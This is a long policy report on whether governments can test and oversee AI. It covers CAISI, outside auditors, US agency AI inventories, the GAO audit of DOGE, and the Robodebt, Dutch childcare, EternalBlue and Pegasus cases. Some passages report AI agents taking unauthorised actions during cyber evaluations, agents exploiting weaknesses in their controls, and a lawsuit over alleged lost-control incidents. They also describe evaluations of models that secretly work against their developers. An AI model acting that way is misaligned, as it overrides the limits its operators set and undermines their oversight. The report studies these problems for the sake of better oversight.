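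Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House science committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what the centre would require.

CAISI's staff are well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. But the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since companies don't have to publish everything testers tell them. The work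 would be easier to judge if CAISI were still publishing its own assessments.

Testing has also had little effect on what the US government does. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took it offline in June, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a contest for influence among the president's advisers, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, the commerce secretary. No official or company is legally required to act on CAISI's findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both decides which models the June executive order covers and sets the standard for that decision, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

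The centre's position has since become less secure. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)). Critics fear that politicians will soften or bury its findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and attention, an understandable hope for an office that the White House ignored in June. But the centre has no permanent director to resist pressure.

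*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, describes ten practices that CAISI, the NSA and CISA published in October for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, to build ways of stopping them quickly, and to use independent auditors. They also define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. A shared definition would make incident reports comparable, but the practices are voluntary.

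### What dependence on the firms means

The best training for testing a frontier model is often a job at a company that builds one. These companies pay far more than governments. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needs to attract experts for temporary "tours of duty". These experts bring knowledge that a career official would take years to acquire. They may also hope to return to the industry, which would give them a reason to avoid antagonizing companies there.

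A government can't simply refuse to hire people who have worked for AI developers. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job as CAISI's director. It did so after realising he had worked at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor left after three months. A conflict-of-interest rule, such as a waiting period before an official may join a developer, would have addressed the same concern without losing Burns's expertise.

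Governments borrow tools as well as people. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits and access for Britain's new biosecurity programme, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. Neither arrangement is improper, and a small agency would be foolish to build everything itself. But a government may hesitate to confront a developer whose gifts it relies on for another programme.

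A developer's terms of access also affect what a test can find. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at an agent's final answer, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An agent can get the right result and still make a serious mistake on the way, so testers need a record of every step. If a developer withholds those records, or provides a version that differs from the one it will release, the regulator may miss faults even if it runs the test correctly.

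Deeper tests are also riskier to run. eWeek reports that agents built on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during the British institute's cyber evaluations, though the institute found no resulting harm outside the test. A regulator therefore needs engineers who can contain an agent's dangerous behaviour as well as draw it out.

These ties don't always weaken oversight. The British institute has been willing to publish faults in every leading model, which suggests that relying on voluntary access hasn't stopped it from criticising developers, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Still, a company that supports testing in general may resist a particular test that would delay its next product.

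### Can outside auditors fill the gap?

If the state can't hire enough testers, it can require or encourage developers to let private testers examine their models. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for weaknesses in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish its findings.

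The evaluators will receive some of the same material as OpenAI's own staff, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is deeper access than a government tester would have through an ordinary user account. OpenAI was under considerable pressure to grant it, because the company had promised independent assessments under the White House accord and California had just sued it over 80 alleged incidents of lost control.

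However, OpenAI chose the four evaluators and decides what each of them needs to see. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit such access or drop an evaluator altogether. This creates a risk of *capture*, in which a checker comes to serve the business it checks, even if nobody is corrupt. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to play down a serious fault, and a developer with several evaluators to choose from can learn which ones do.

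State laws may make outside audits more regular. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which stops developers from cancelling them when they become inconvenient. California has provided for a registry of auditors, which can exclude incompetent ones. But if developers still choose and pay auditors from the registry, they can choose the most lenient.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license and oversee auditors. According to Transformer, every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. CAISI could at least withdraw the licence of an auditor that missed obvious faults, but it would need enough skilled staff to recognise those faults, so auditors can add to a regulator's capacity but not entirely replace it.

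The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres that the federal government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess AI models. These centres have secure facilities and experience with defence agencies, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money. Their assessments would add time and cost, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal deals well with capture by firms but does less about pressure from the government, which would both fund the centres and use the models they assess.

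### The weakest step in each body

The AI Office's weak point is testing. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. The office is close to that position, because it can fine a developer for a misleading answer but may struggle to recognise one until its test environments work. It does have enforcement powers, though it has not yet used them against model developers.

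The British institute's access to models failed in September, but its lack of any enforcement power is a greater weakness. If its testers found an intolerable danger in a model, they could warn ministers and the developer, but the developer could still release it. A new regulator would be more likely to fix enforcement than access, because Parliament can forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain but can't make the US government let the company hand over a model for testing.

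CAISI is weakest at the fourth step, reaching a decision. It also has no enforcement powers, but the Commerce Department, which houses it, does. The department's use of those powers affected Anthropic's customers in June. Officials don't have to consult CAISI's evidence before using them, or explain themselves if they ignore it, and raising CAISI's budget to $100 million would not change that.

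## Do governments follow the rules they set for their own use of AI?

A government that fails to check its own agencies can't blame a lack of access, as it might with a private company, because it employs the staff and owns the records. The United States is the best place to see whether this advantage helps, because its record is the most public. Some of that record looks bad partly because journalists can find blank entries in what the government publishes.

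### Forty-five requirements

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, made the first systematic check. They divided two executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements, such as publishing a plan. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that the government had carried out each one, and could verify fewer than 40 percent.

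The researchers found that around 88 percent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI hadn't done so. They also checked up to 220 agencies for an *AI use case inventory*, a published list of the AI systems an agency uses. Nearly half had none, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

The study measured an *implementation gap*, the difference between the AI rules a government has adopted and those it can show it carries out. The researchers acknowledged that this method would count an agency as failing if it met a requirement without telling anyone. That hardly matters for requirements to publish, because an agency that doesn't publish its inventory has broken the rule, however carefully it compiled the inventory.

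Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of experts, staff and committed leaders. By one estimate they cite, fewer than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs took government jobs in 2020, while 60 percent went to industry. They also blamed the orders for not making clear which agencies had to comply, what counted as AI or how to interpret an agency's silence.

These findings are four years old. Congress has since required the inventories by statute, and the White House has issued much more detailed instructions.

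### What the budget office requires

The instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It issued memorandum M-24-10 under President Biden in 2024 and replaced it with M-25-21 under President Trump in April 2025. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two memoranda in detail, and the main differences are these:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
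|---|---|---|
| **Uses under stricter rules** | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| **Reviewer** | The agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board | Anyone in the agency who didn't help develop the system |
| **Checks after launch** | Continuous monitoring | Reassessment on a schedule that the agency sets |
| **Rights of people affected** | Notice, opt-out, human review and remedies | Remedies or appeals |
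| **Exceptions** | Waivers | Waivers, and an exemption for small pilots |

Under the current memorandum, a use is *high-impact* when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone. If benefits officers stop payments because of a model's fraud score, that use should qualify, but using a model only to draft the letter notifying the claimant should not. Many uses are harder to classify because an agency can argue that an official makes the decision and the model only helps.

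In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But a low ranking from such software could keep an applicant from being hired.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make each high-impact use of AI comply with the rules or stop it. They had to test each system before launch, assess its likely effects, watch for harm, train staff, build in fail-safes, offer appeals and collect feedback from users.

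The agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other officials, can waive any of these practices if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede the agency's work. The officer must track the waivers and report them to OMB. Pilots are exempt from the full requirements if they are limited in size and duration and the officer approves them. So the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether the safeguards apply to it. Langevin adds that some chief AI officers also have unrelated duties and little support.

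It is hard to tell how many waivers agencies have granted. Of the four agencies whose compliance plans Langevin examined, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the General Services Administration, which manages much federal procurement, disclosed no figure. The Labor Department and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency said they expected to grant none, but the latter was still writing its procedure for granting waivers, so its forecast is weak evidence.

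### What the inventories contain

The number of AI uses that US federal agencies reported in their inventories rose from roughly 700 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 (FedScoop, *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*) and 3,611 in 2025 (Smith 2026, *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*).

That is a rise of 69 percent, but part of it comes from a change in what was counted. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the whole increase. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA said its actual use had not changed much, because it had started to include research projects. Most of the government's listed uses were still in the pilot stage or earlier, and about 9 percent had already ended.

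The inventories leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and secret uses at other agencies, so they don't cover the NSA's work with Mythos. Even perfect compliance with the inventory rules would show little about the uses with the most potential for abuse.

When the April deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies whether they had met it. The answers in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* varied widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or dropped every use that did not comply.

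NASA told the reporters that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring as unfinished. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no entry about appeals. The General Services Administration hadn't sorted its uses by risk, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the deadline applied to any of them.

The agencies wrote these descriptions themselves, and a completed field doesn't prove that a test was good. But publishing the inventories lets outsiders check an agency's assurances. The mismatch at NASA came to light because the agency had to publish its inventory, and reporters could compare it with what its spokesperson had told them.

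### A file that got thinner

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI inventory months after the deadline. The department has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI, and until the update, outsiders had no information about safeguards for some of them. The entry for Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, a Customs and Border Protection tool, lost information in the update.

Anyone tracing such a tool from purchase to use would want the contract, the test results, the impact assessment and a record of travellers' complaints. The January inventory contained at least some of this information. It classed the tool as high-impact, and the agency had filled in the risk management sections. In the update, the agency reclassified the tool as "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason and erased those sections, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory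 raises more questions than it answers*.

The agency may have had a legitimate reason. It might have reviewed the tool and found that officers don't rely on it, and OMB doesn't require the same practices for uses that aren't high-impact. DHS gave a similar reason when it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition, saying the database works as an advanced search function and isn't a principal basis for any decision. For the traveller tool, though, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the change was justified or just convenient. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that the decision most in need of an explanation was explained the least.

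Reclassification makes missed requirements harder to count. An agency can comply by testing a system, switching it off or deciding that the rule doesn't cover it, and all three look the same in a summary table. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) told the agency to classify its high-impact uses better and to set up an AI governance board.

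### The audit of DOGE

An audit should be a stronger check than an inventory, because an agency chooses what to list in its inventory, while an auditor can ask for the underlying records. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published the results of an 18-month attempt to conduct such an audit at six agencies.

GAO's *DOGE* (2026) examines which systems teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) could use and whether agencies made them follow security rules. Trump created DOGE, a cost-cutting programme associated with Elon Musk, on his first day back in office. His order told agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and computer systems.

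The audit wasn't about AI, but an agency that lets an AI agent work on its files has to settle the same questions, such as which systems the agent can enter, whether it can change data or only read it, and who keeps the log. An agency that can't or won't account for six human visitors is unlikely to do better at accounting for an AI agent that runs around the clock.

| Agency | What it gave GAO | What it withheld |
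|---|---|---|
| **Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)** | Some levels of access to eight systems; proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four had security training | Proof of training for the others |
| **Education** | Rules of behaviour signed by five of six team members | The sixth signature; details of access levels |
| **Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)** | Partial information on systems; evidence of two background checks | Whether a check from 2017 had a favourable result |
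| **National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)** | Partial information on systems | Everything on security controls |
| **VA** | A statement that access was standard | The list of systems and everything on controls |
| **SBA** | No list of systems | Everything on controls |

Four of the agencies reported that their teams could access more than 23 systems in total, which held contracts, grants, personnel files and financial data. But GAO couldn't establish whether a given team member could see or alter personal information.

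Most agencies gave some reason for not cooperating fully with GAO's audit of DOGE's data practices, but the SBA gave none. CFPB, Education and the SEC cited lawsuits or the nature of the information, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026). CFPB also called the review a "fishing expedition", according to MeriTalk's *GAO*.

NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no legal authority to audit at the request of a ranking member, the most senior minority-party member of a committee. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a second agency also challenged GAO's authority. A Bureaucracy Times blog post, *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), identifies that agency as the SEC, which reportedly thought that only a committee or its chair could request an audit.

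GAO replied, in remarks quoted by FedScoop, that it has "ample statutory authority" and that none of the agencies' reasons reduces its right to the records. It said it had often obtained the same kind of information in earlier cybersecurity audits and kept it confidential. GAO's view of its own powers doesn't settle the dispute, because it is a party to it. But its point about past practice is a factual one, and it weakens the claim that the requests were unusual.

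### Why missing records matter without proof of abuse

After 18 months of auditing, GAO's report doesn't accuse DOGE of stealing or misusing anything at the six agencies, but the auditors lacked the access they needed to rule it out. CFPB and the SEC told GAO that they knew of no security or privacy incidents involving their DOGE teams, but they didn't let it into the systems that track incidents and users' activity. An agency would say the same thing whether it had no incidents or had failed to notice them, so the statement doesn't help an auditor tell which is true.

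GAO's audits of two other bodies show what auditors can find out when there are records. At the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which pays out tax refunds and benefits, GAO found that one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data from three payment systems. The bureau had also mistakenly given him temporary power to change and delete data in one of them. GAO found no evidence that he had used that power.

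According to FedScoop's *DOGE duo ducked security rules during Treasury stint, GAO finds*, GAO found that a DOGE employee had sent an email outside the bureau, without its approval, with an unencrypted file containing details of 350 people. GAO made six recommendations to the bureau, which had carried out none of them by September.

The National Labor Relations Board gave GAO auditors its sign-in logs, which showed no DOGE sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025. GAO notes that a board employee had alleged that DOGE staff arrived in March and broke into the board's case files. The logs GAO reviewed begin after that, so they don't show whether DOGE staff signed in during March.

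Auditors won't have records of some government AI use. In August the National Archives told agencies that they need not apply the usual retention rules to AI used for "personal convenience", as Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. This is reasonable when an official asks a chatbot to tidy a sentence, but riskier when the official decides a case from a chatbot's summary of the claimant's file, since there would be no record of a bad summary.

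DOGE's training record isn't encouraging. Of 64 DOGE staff at nine agencies, GAO could confirm that 49 had taken ethics training but only 18 had taken records management training, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance*. Ten more agencies sent GAO nothing in time.

GAO is also getting weaker. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that almost 200 employees have left, and that GAO's acting head told Congress its information technology group was among the hardest hit. That group would be hard to replace quickly.

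Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, to run GAO for the next 15 years. A Senate committee approved him 8 to 7 on 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog* (2026). FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* reports that he gave senators that assurance. If the full Senate confirms him, though, he will move from OMB, which writes the government's AI rules, to GAO, which audits whether agencies follow them.

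### Duties that nobody outside can invoke

Britain asks its departments for fewer entries than the United States does but wants more detail in each, and in both countries the body that uses a tool writes the entry. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central departments in 2024, a department publishes a plain description of a tool and a technical account of its data, its part in decisions and the human checks on it. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained about this that spring. Someone who already suspects a particular tool would find a British record more useful than a line in an American inventory, but for a long time the British register was unlikely to include that tool.

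Even a complete register might not help someone a system has harmed. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, studied this problem in North Carolina, a state unusually open about its AI policy. They read 49 governance documents from 19 states and checked whether each provision creates a duty for an agency or a right that an affected person can invoke. They also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council before and after it published a roadmap in July 2026.

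North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to send the notice, its managers may object, but the framework gives the resident no grounds for a lawsuit or an appeal. The state's rules for challenging and correcting AI decisions were still advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "visibility-first governance" because the state can see its systems well before residents can do anything about them.

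The study doesn't show that North Carolina treats people badly, because it covers documents and the views of insiders, not the outcomes of cases. Residents may still have an ordinary right to appeal against, for example, a benefits decision. The roadmap also gives each missing protection an owner and a date, so the gap may be temporary. The researchers worry that people will trust the state because of its inventories and public plan before anyone can hold it to the plan.

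The 2025 federal memorandum kept the right to appeal but dropped the requirements to tell people about the AI and let them opt out. A right to appeal is much less useful to someone who doesn't know that a model was involved, because they will argue about the facts of the case when the fault may be in the software.

### Unable or unwilling?

The shortages that Lawrence and colleagues described still explain some failures. According to Langevin, the court services agency hadn't finished its waiver procedure because it is small and short of resources. A government shutdown delayed the 2025 inventories. Money, staff and clearer instructions, rather than threats, would probably fix problems like these.

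Shortages don't explain why the Education Department failed to produce one signed form after repeated requests. How much work it takes to produce a record is one of the better clues to why it is missing. Another is how the agency has handled similar requests, and GAO says it has previously reached agreements with CFPB, Education and the SEC over the same kinds of sensitive information. The VA is perhaps the clearest case. It completed nine fields for each of 90 AI uses when OMB asked, but it didn't give GAO a list of the systems that DOGE could access. Different offices may have handled the two requests, but a department that managed the larger task could presumably have managed the smaller one.

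According to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026), GAO's general counsel told staff in May that there had been "some outright denials", sometimes on the ground that the request came from a ranking member, which at present means a Democrat. A staff shortage would not explain denials made on that ground, since it would slow an agency's responses to everyone.

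Still, the pattern isn't universal or new. Under Biden, the Education Department regularly delayed giving GAO information until members of Congress intervened. The general counsel also told NOTUS that GAO gets what it needs for most of its work. GAO doesn't count the audits that agencies obstruct, so nobody knows how common refusal has become. A lawyer's worry about a pending lawsuit may also be sincere. The two explanations can both be true, since an agency that doesn't want to answer questions can choose not to hire the people or keep the logs it would need to answer them.

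Democrats will chair the committees from January, which will be a good test of whether the law was NOAA's real reason for withholding the records. NOAA objected only to requests from ranking members, so that objection won't apply when a chair asks. The objection was probably sincere if NOAA then hands over the records, but probably not its real reason for refusing if it raises a new one.

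## What happened when states used powerful software without adequate controls?

Courts, royal commissions and parliamentary committees sometimes obtain records that an agency has withheld, usually years after the harm. Four such cases cover the three ways a government can fail with a powerful tool: error, loss of control and deliberate abuse. Because they were selected as failures, they show how failures happen but not how often. Governments run many data-matching programmes that never lead to an inquiry, and some failures presumably stay secret. None of the four cases involved frontier AI, and the one that affected the most people relied on arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand.

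### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The tax office only had earnings totals for longer periods, so the system divided each total evenly between the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

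Suppose a student is on one employer's payroll all year. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In the other 13 she earns nothing, claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

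| A fortnight on benefits | True figures | Figures after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| **Income** | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| **Benefit due** | A$500 | A$50 |
| **Benefit paid** | A$500 | A$500 |
| **Apparent overpayment** | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the student appears to owe A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. But ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* reports that the social policy professor Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the royal commission on the scheme, found that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income from work. Averaging can also err in a recipient's favour, by hiding a fortnight in which she earned more than the threshold, but the system checked only for overpayments.

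The government already had a control that would have caught the mistake. Before the online system, an official who saw a discrepancy asked the employer when the person had earned the money, according to Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. Robodebt replaced that inquiry with an automatic letter asking the recipient to explain. Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement of a class action, recorded in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that people often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. If they couldn't, the system treated the average as their real income and raised a debt.

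Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely said that officials would not change how they assessed income. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government kept using it and did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. It conceded the point in a test case in November 2019.

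By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Ministers had expected the package of measures containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the government cancelled the debts, promised refunds and paid an A$112 million settlement in 2021. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. The court expects the last individually assessed claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended (Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

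In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. The royal commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. Based on these, claimants accused five senior officials of knowing that the scheme was unlawful or not caring whether it was. The case settled before the accusation went to trial, but Justice Beach thought it was clearly stronger for the period after the start of 2017. An honest mistake can become something closer to abuse if officials continue it once they know about it, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it was until they see the files.

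The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, it found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither official for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible.

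The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. The government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It rejected a 57th, which would have ended automatic secrecy for cabinet documents. That seems a poor choice, because a misleading cabinet document started the scheme.

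### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a more sophisticated tool, a self-learning model that scored applications for childcare benefit by risk from 2013. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Until 2018, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials received no explanation for a high score, so they couldn't tell whether it reflected a suspicious claim or just the applicant's citizenship.

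A high score led to a review, not directly to a debt. Most of the damage came later, because officials and courts read the law as all-or-nothing. Suppose a parent received €10,000 on condition that she paid €1,000 of the childcare costs herself. If she could prove she had paid only €900, she could have to repay the whole €10,000. Officials often treated gaps like this as fraud, and denied affordable repayment plans to parents they believed had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

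The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the families had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges. The government resigned the following month.

The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, but was still processing their claims in 2025. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

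The model probably did less harm than the repayment rule, but officials used it to help decide which families to apply the rule to. A better model would have flagged fewer innocent parents, but the rule would still have ruined those who had lost a receipt.

People could appeal in both countries. In Australia they often won, but each win cancelled only one debt while the system sent out thousands more letters. In the Netherlands, judges made the same mistake as the officials. An appeal protects other people only if someone is responsible for noticing repeated similar rulings and has the power to stop the programme, and neither government had given anyone that job.

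### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA built a hacking tool called EternalBlue that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over computers through their network, without the owners clicking on anything. The agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, according to a Washington Post investigation in May 2017. Some officials had worried about what would happen if others obtained the tool.

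In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the group released EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, hackers used it to launch WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

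Britain's National Audit Office found that the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led the health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. The health service shares the blame. Its digital agency had told hospitals to install Microsoft's patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had.

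Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's hacking tool. The agency had some of the world's best hackers, but finding flaws is a different skill from guarding files, which depends on routine work such as limiting how many people have wide access and watching what they copy. In August 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully carried out the controls on people with wide access that it had promised after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. Software is also harder to guard than most weapons, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

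Even perfect security might not have kept the tools out of other hands, because an agency exposes a tool whenever it uses it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group linked to China had used variants of other NSA tools in 2016, before the Shadow Brokers released them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret for so long was at least as important as the theft. The agency used EternalBlue to gather intelligence, while hospitals and businesses that didn't know it existed bore the risk. They needed someone to argue for them when officials reviewed that decision. In November 2017, the US government published its rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, which give several departments a say. But the deliberations are secret and the NSA provides the secretariat, so outsiders still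 can't tell how much weight officials give to hospitals' interests.

The United States charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 but has been unable to arrest him. Prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone with giving the tools to the Shadow Brokers.

### Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware that can take over a phone and copy its messages, in some versions without the owner doing anything. Its Israeli maker, NSO Group, has long said it sells only to vetted governments, to fight serious crime and terrorism.

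Israel's defence ministry had to license each export, and NSO also did its own vetting, which it described in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021). Its staff considered which agency wanted Pegasus, the proposed use, and the country's record on matters such as human rights and corruption. The contract limited how the customer could use the spyware. If someone complained, NSO could ask the customer for its logs and cut off its access. The company said its vetting had led it to turn down more than $300 million of business.

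NSO therefore checked customers before a sale and after a complaint, but said it could not see whom they targeted in between. That was a serious gap, because people who don't know somebody is reading their messages can't complain.

Independent investigators documented governments in Mexico and the Middle East using NSO Group's Pegasus spyware against journalists, dissidents and human rights workers, according to Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*. One campaign in 2019 compromised about 1,400 WhatsApp accounts in 20 countries. In El Salvador, someone used Pegasus against staff of the news outlet El Faro at least 226 times, more often in the days before it published major investigations (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*).

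Democracies abused Pegasus too. Poland's prosecutor general reported in 2024 that Polish agencies had used it on 578 people over six years. Some may have been legitimate suspects, but researchers found it on the phone of the senator who was running the opposition's 2019 election campaign. Poland would have looked like a safe customer because it is a member of the European Union with elections and courts.

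WhatsApp's lawsuit cast doubt on NSO's claim that it was only a supplier. Filings unsealed in 2024 described a system in which the customer entered a phone number and NSO's technology handled the rest. They also showed that NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse, so it could act against abuse when it chose to, but it had a financial reason not to look for it closely.

The American government put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, barring American firms from supplying it with technology, and NSO has failed to get off the list. In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp's owner, Meta, $167 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp (Kovacs 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO had warned that such an order could put it out of business (Singh 2026, *Meta declares war on Israeli spyware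 firm*).

In June 2026, Meta accused the spyware maker NSO of breaking a court order by sending malicious links to fewer than ten people, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon. In October, a judge refused to hold NSO in contempt, partly because Meta had chosen to withhold details of its evidence (Smalley (2026), *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She also found that the order barred NSO from creating new accounts but did not clearly bar it from using existing ones (Dreid (2026), *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*).

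The victims have done worse in court than Meta. El Faro's journalists asked an American court to make NSO delete their data and name the client that had ordered the surveillance. In September 2026, almost four years after they sued, a judge dismissed the case because it didn't belong in California. The journalists plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

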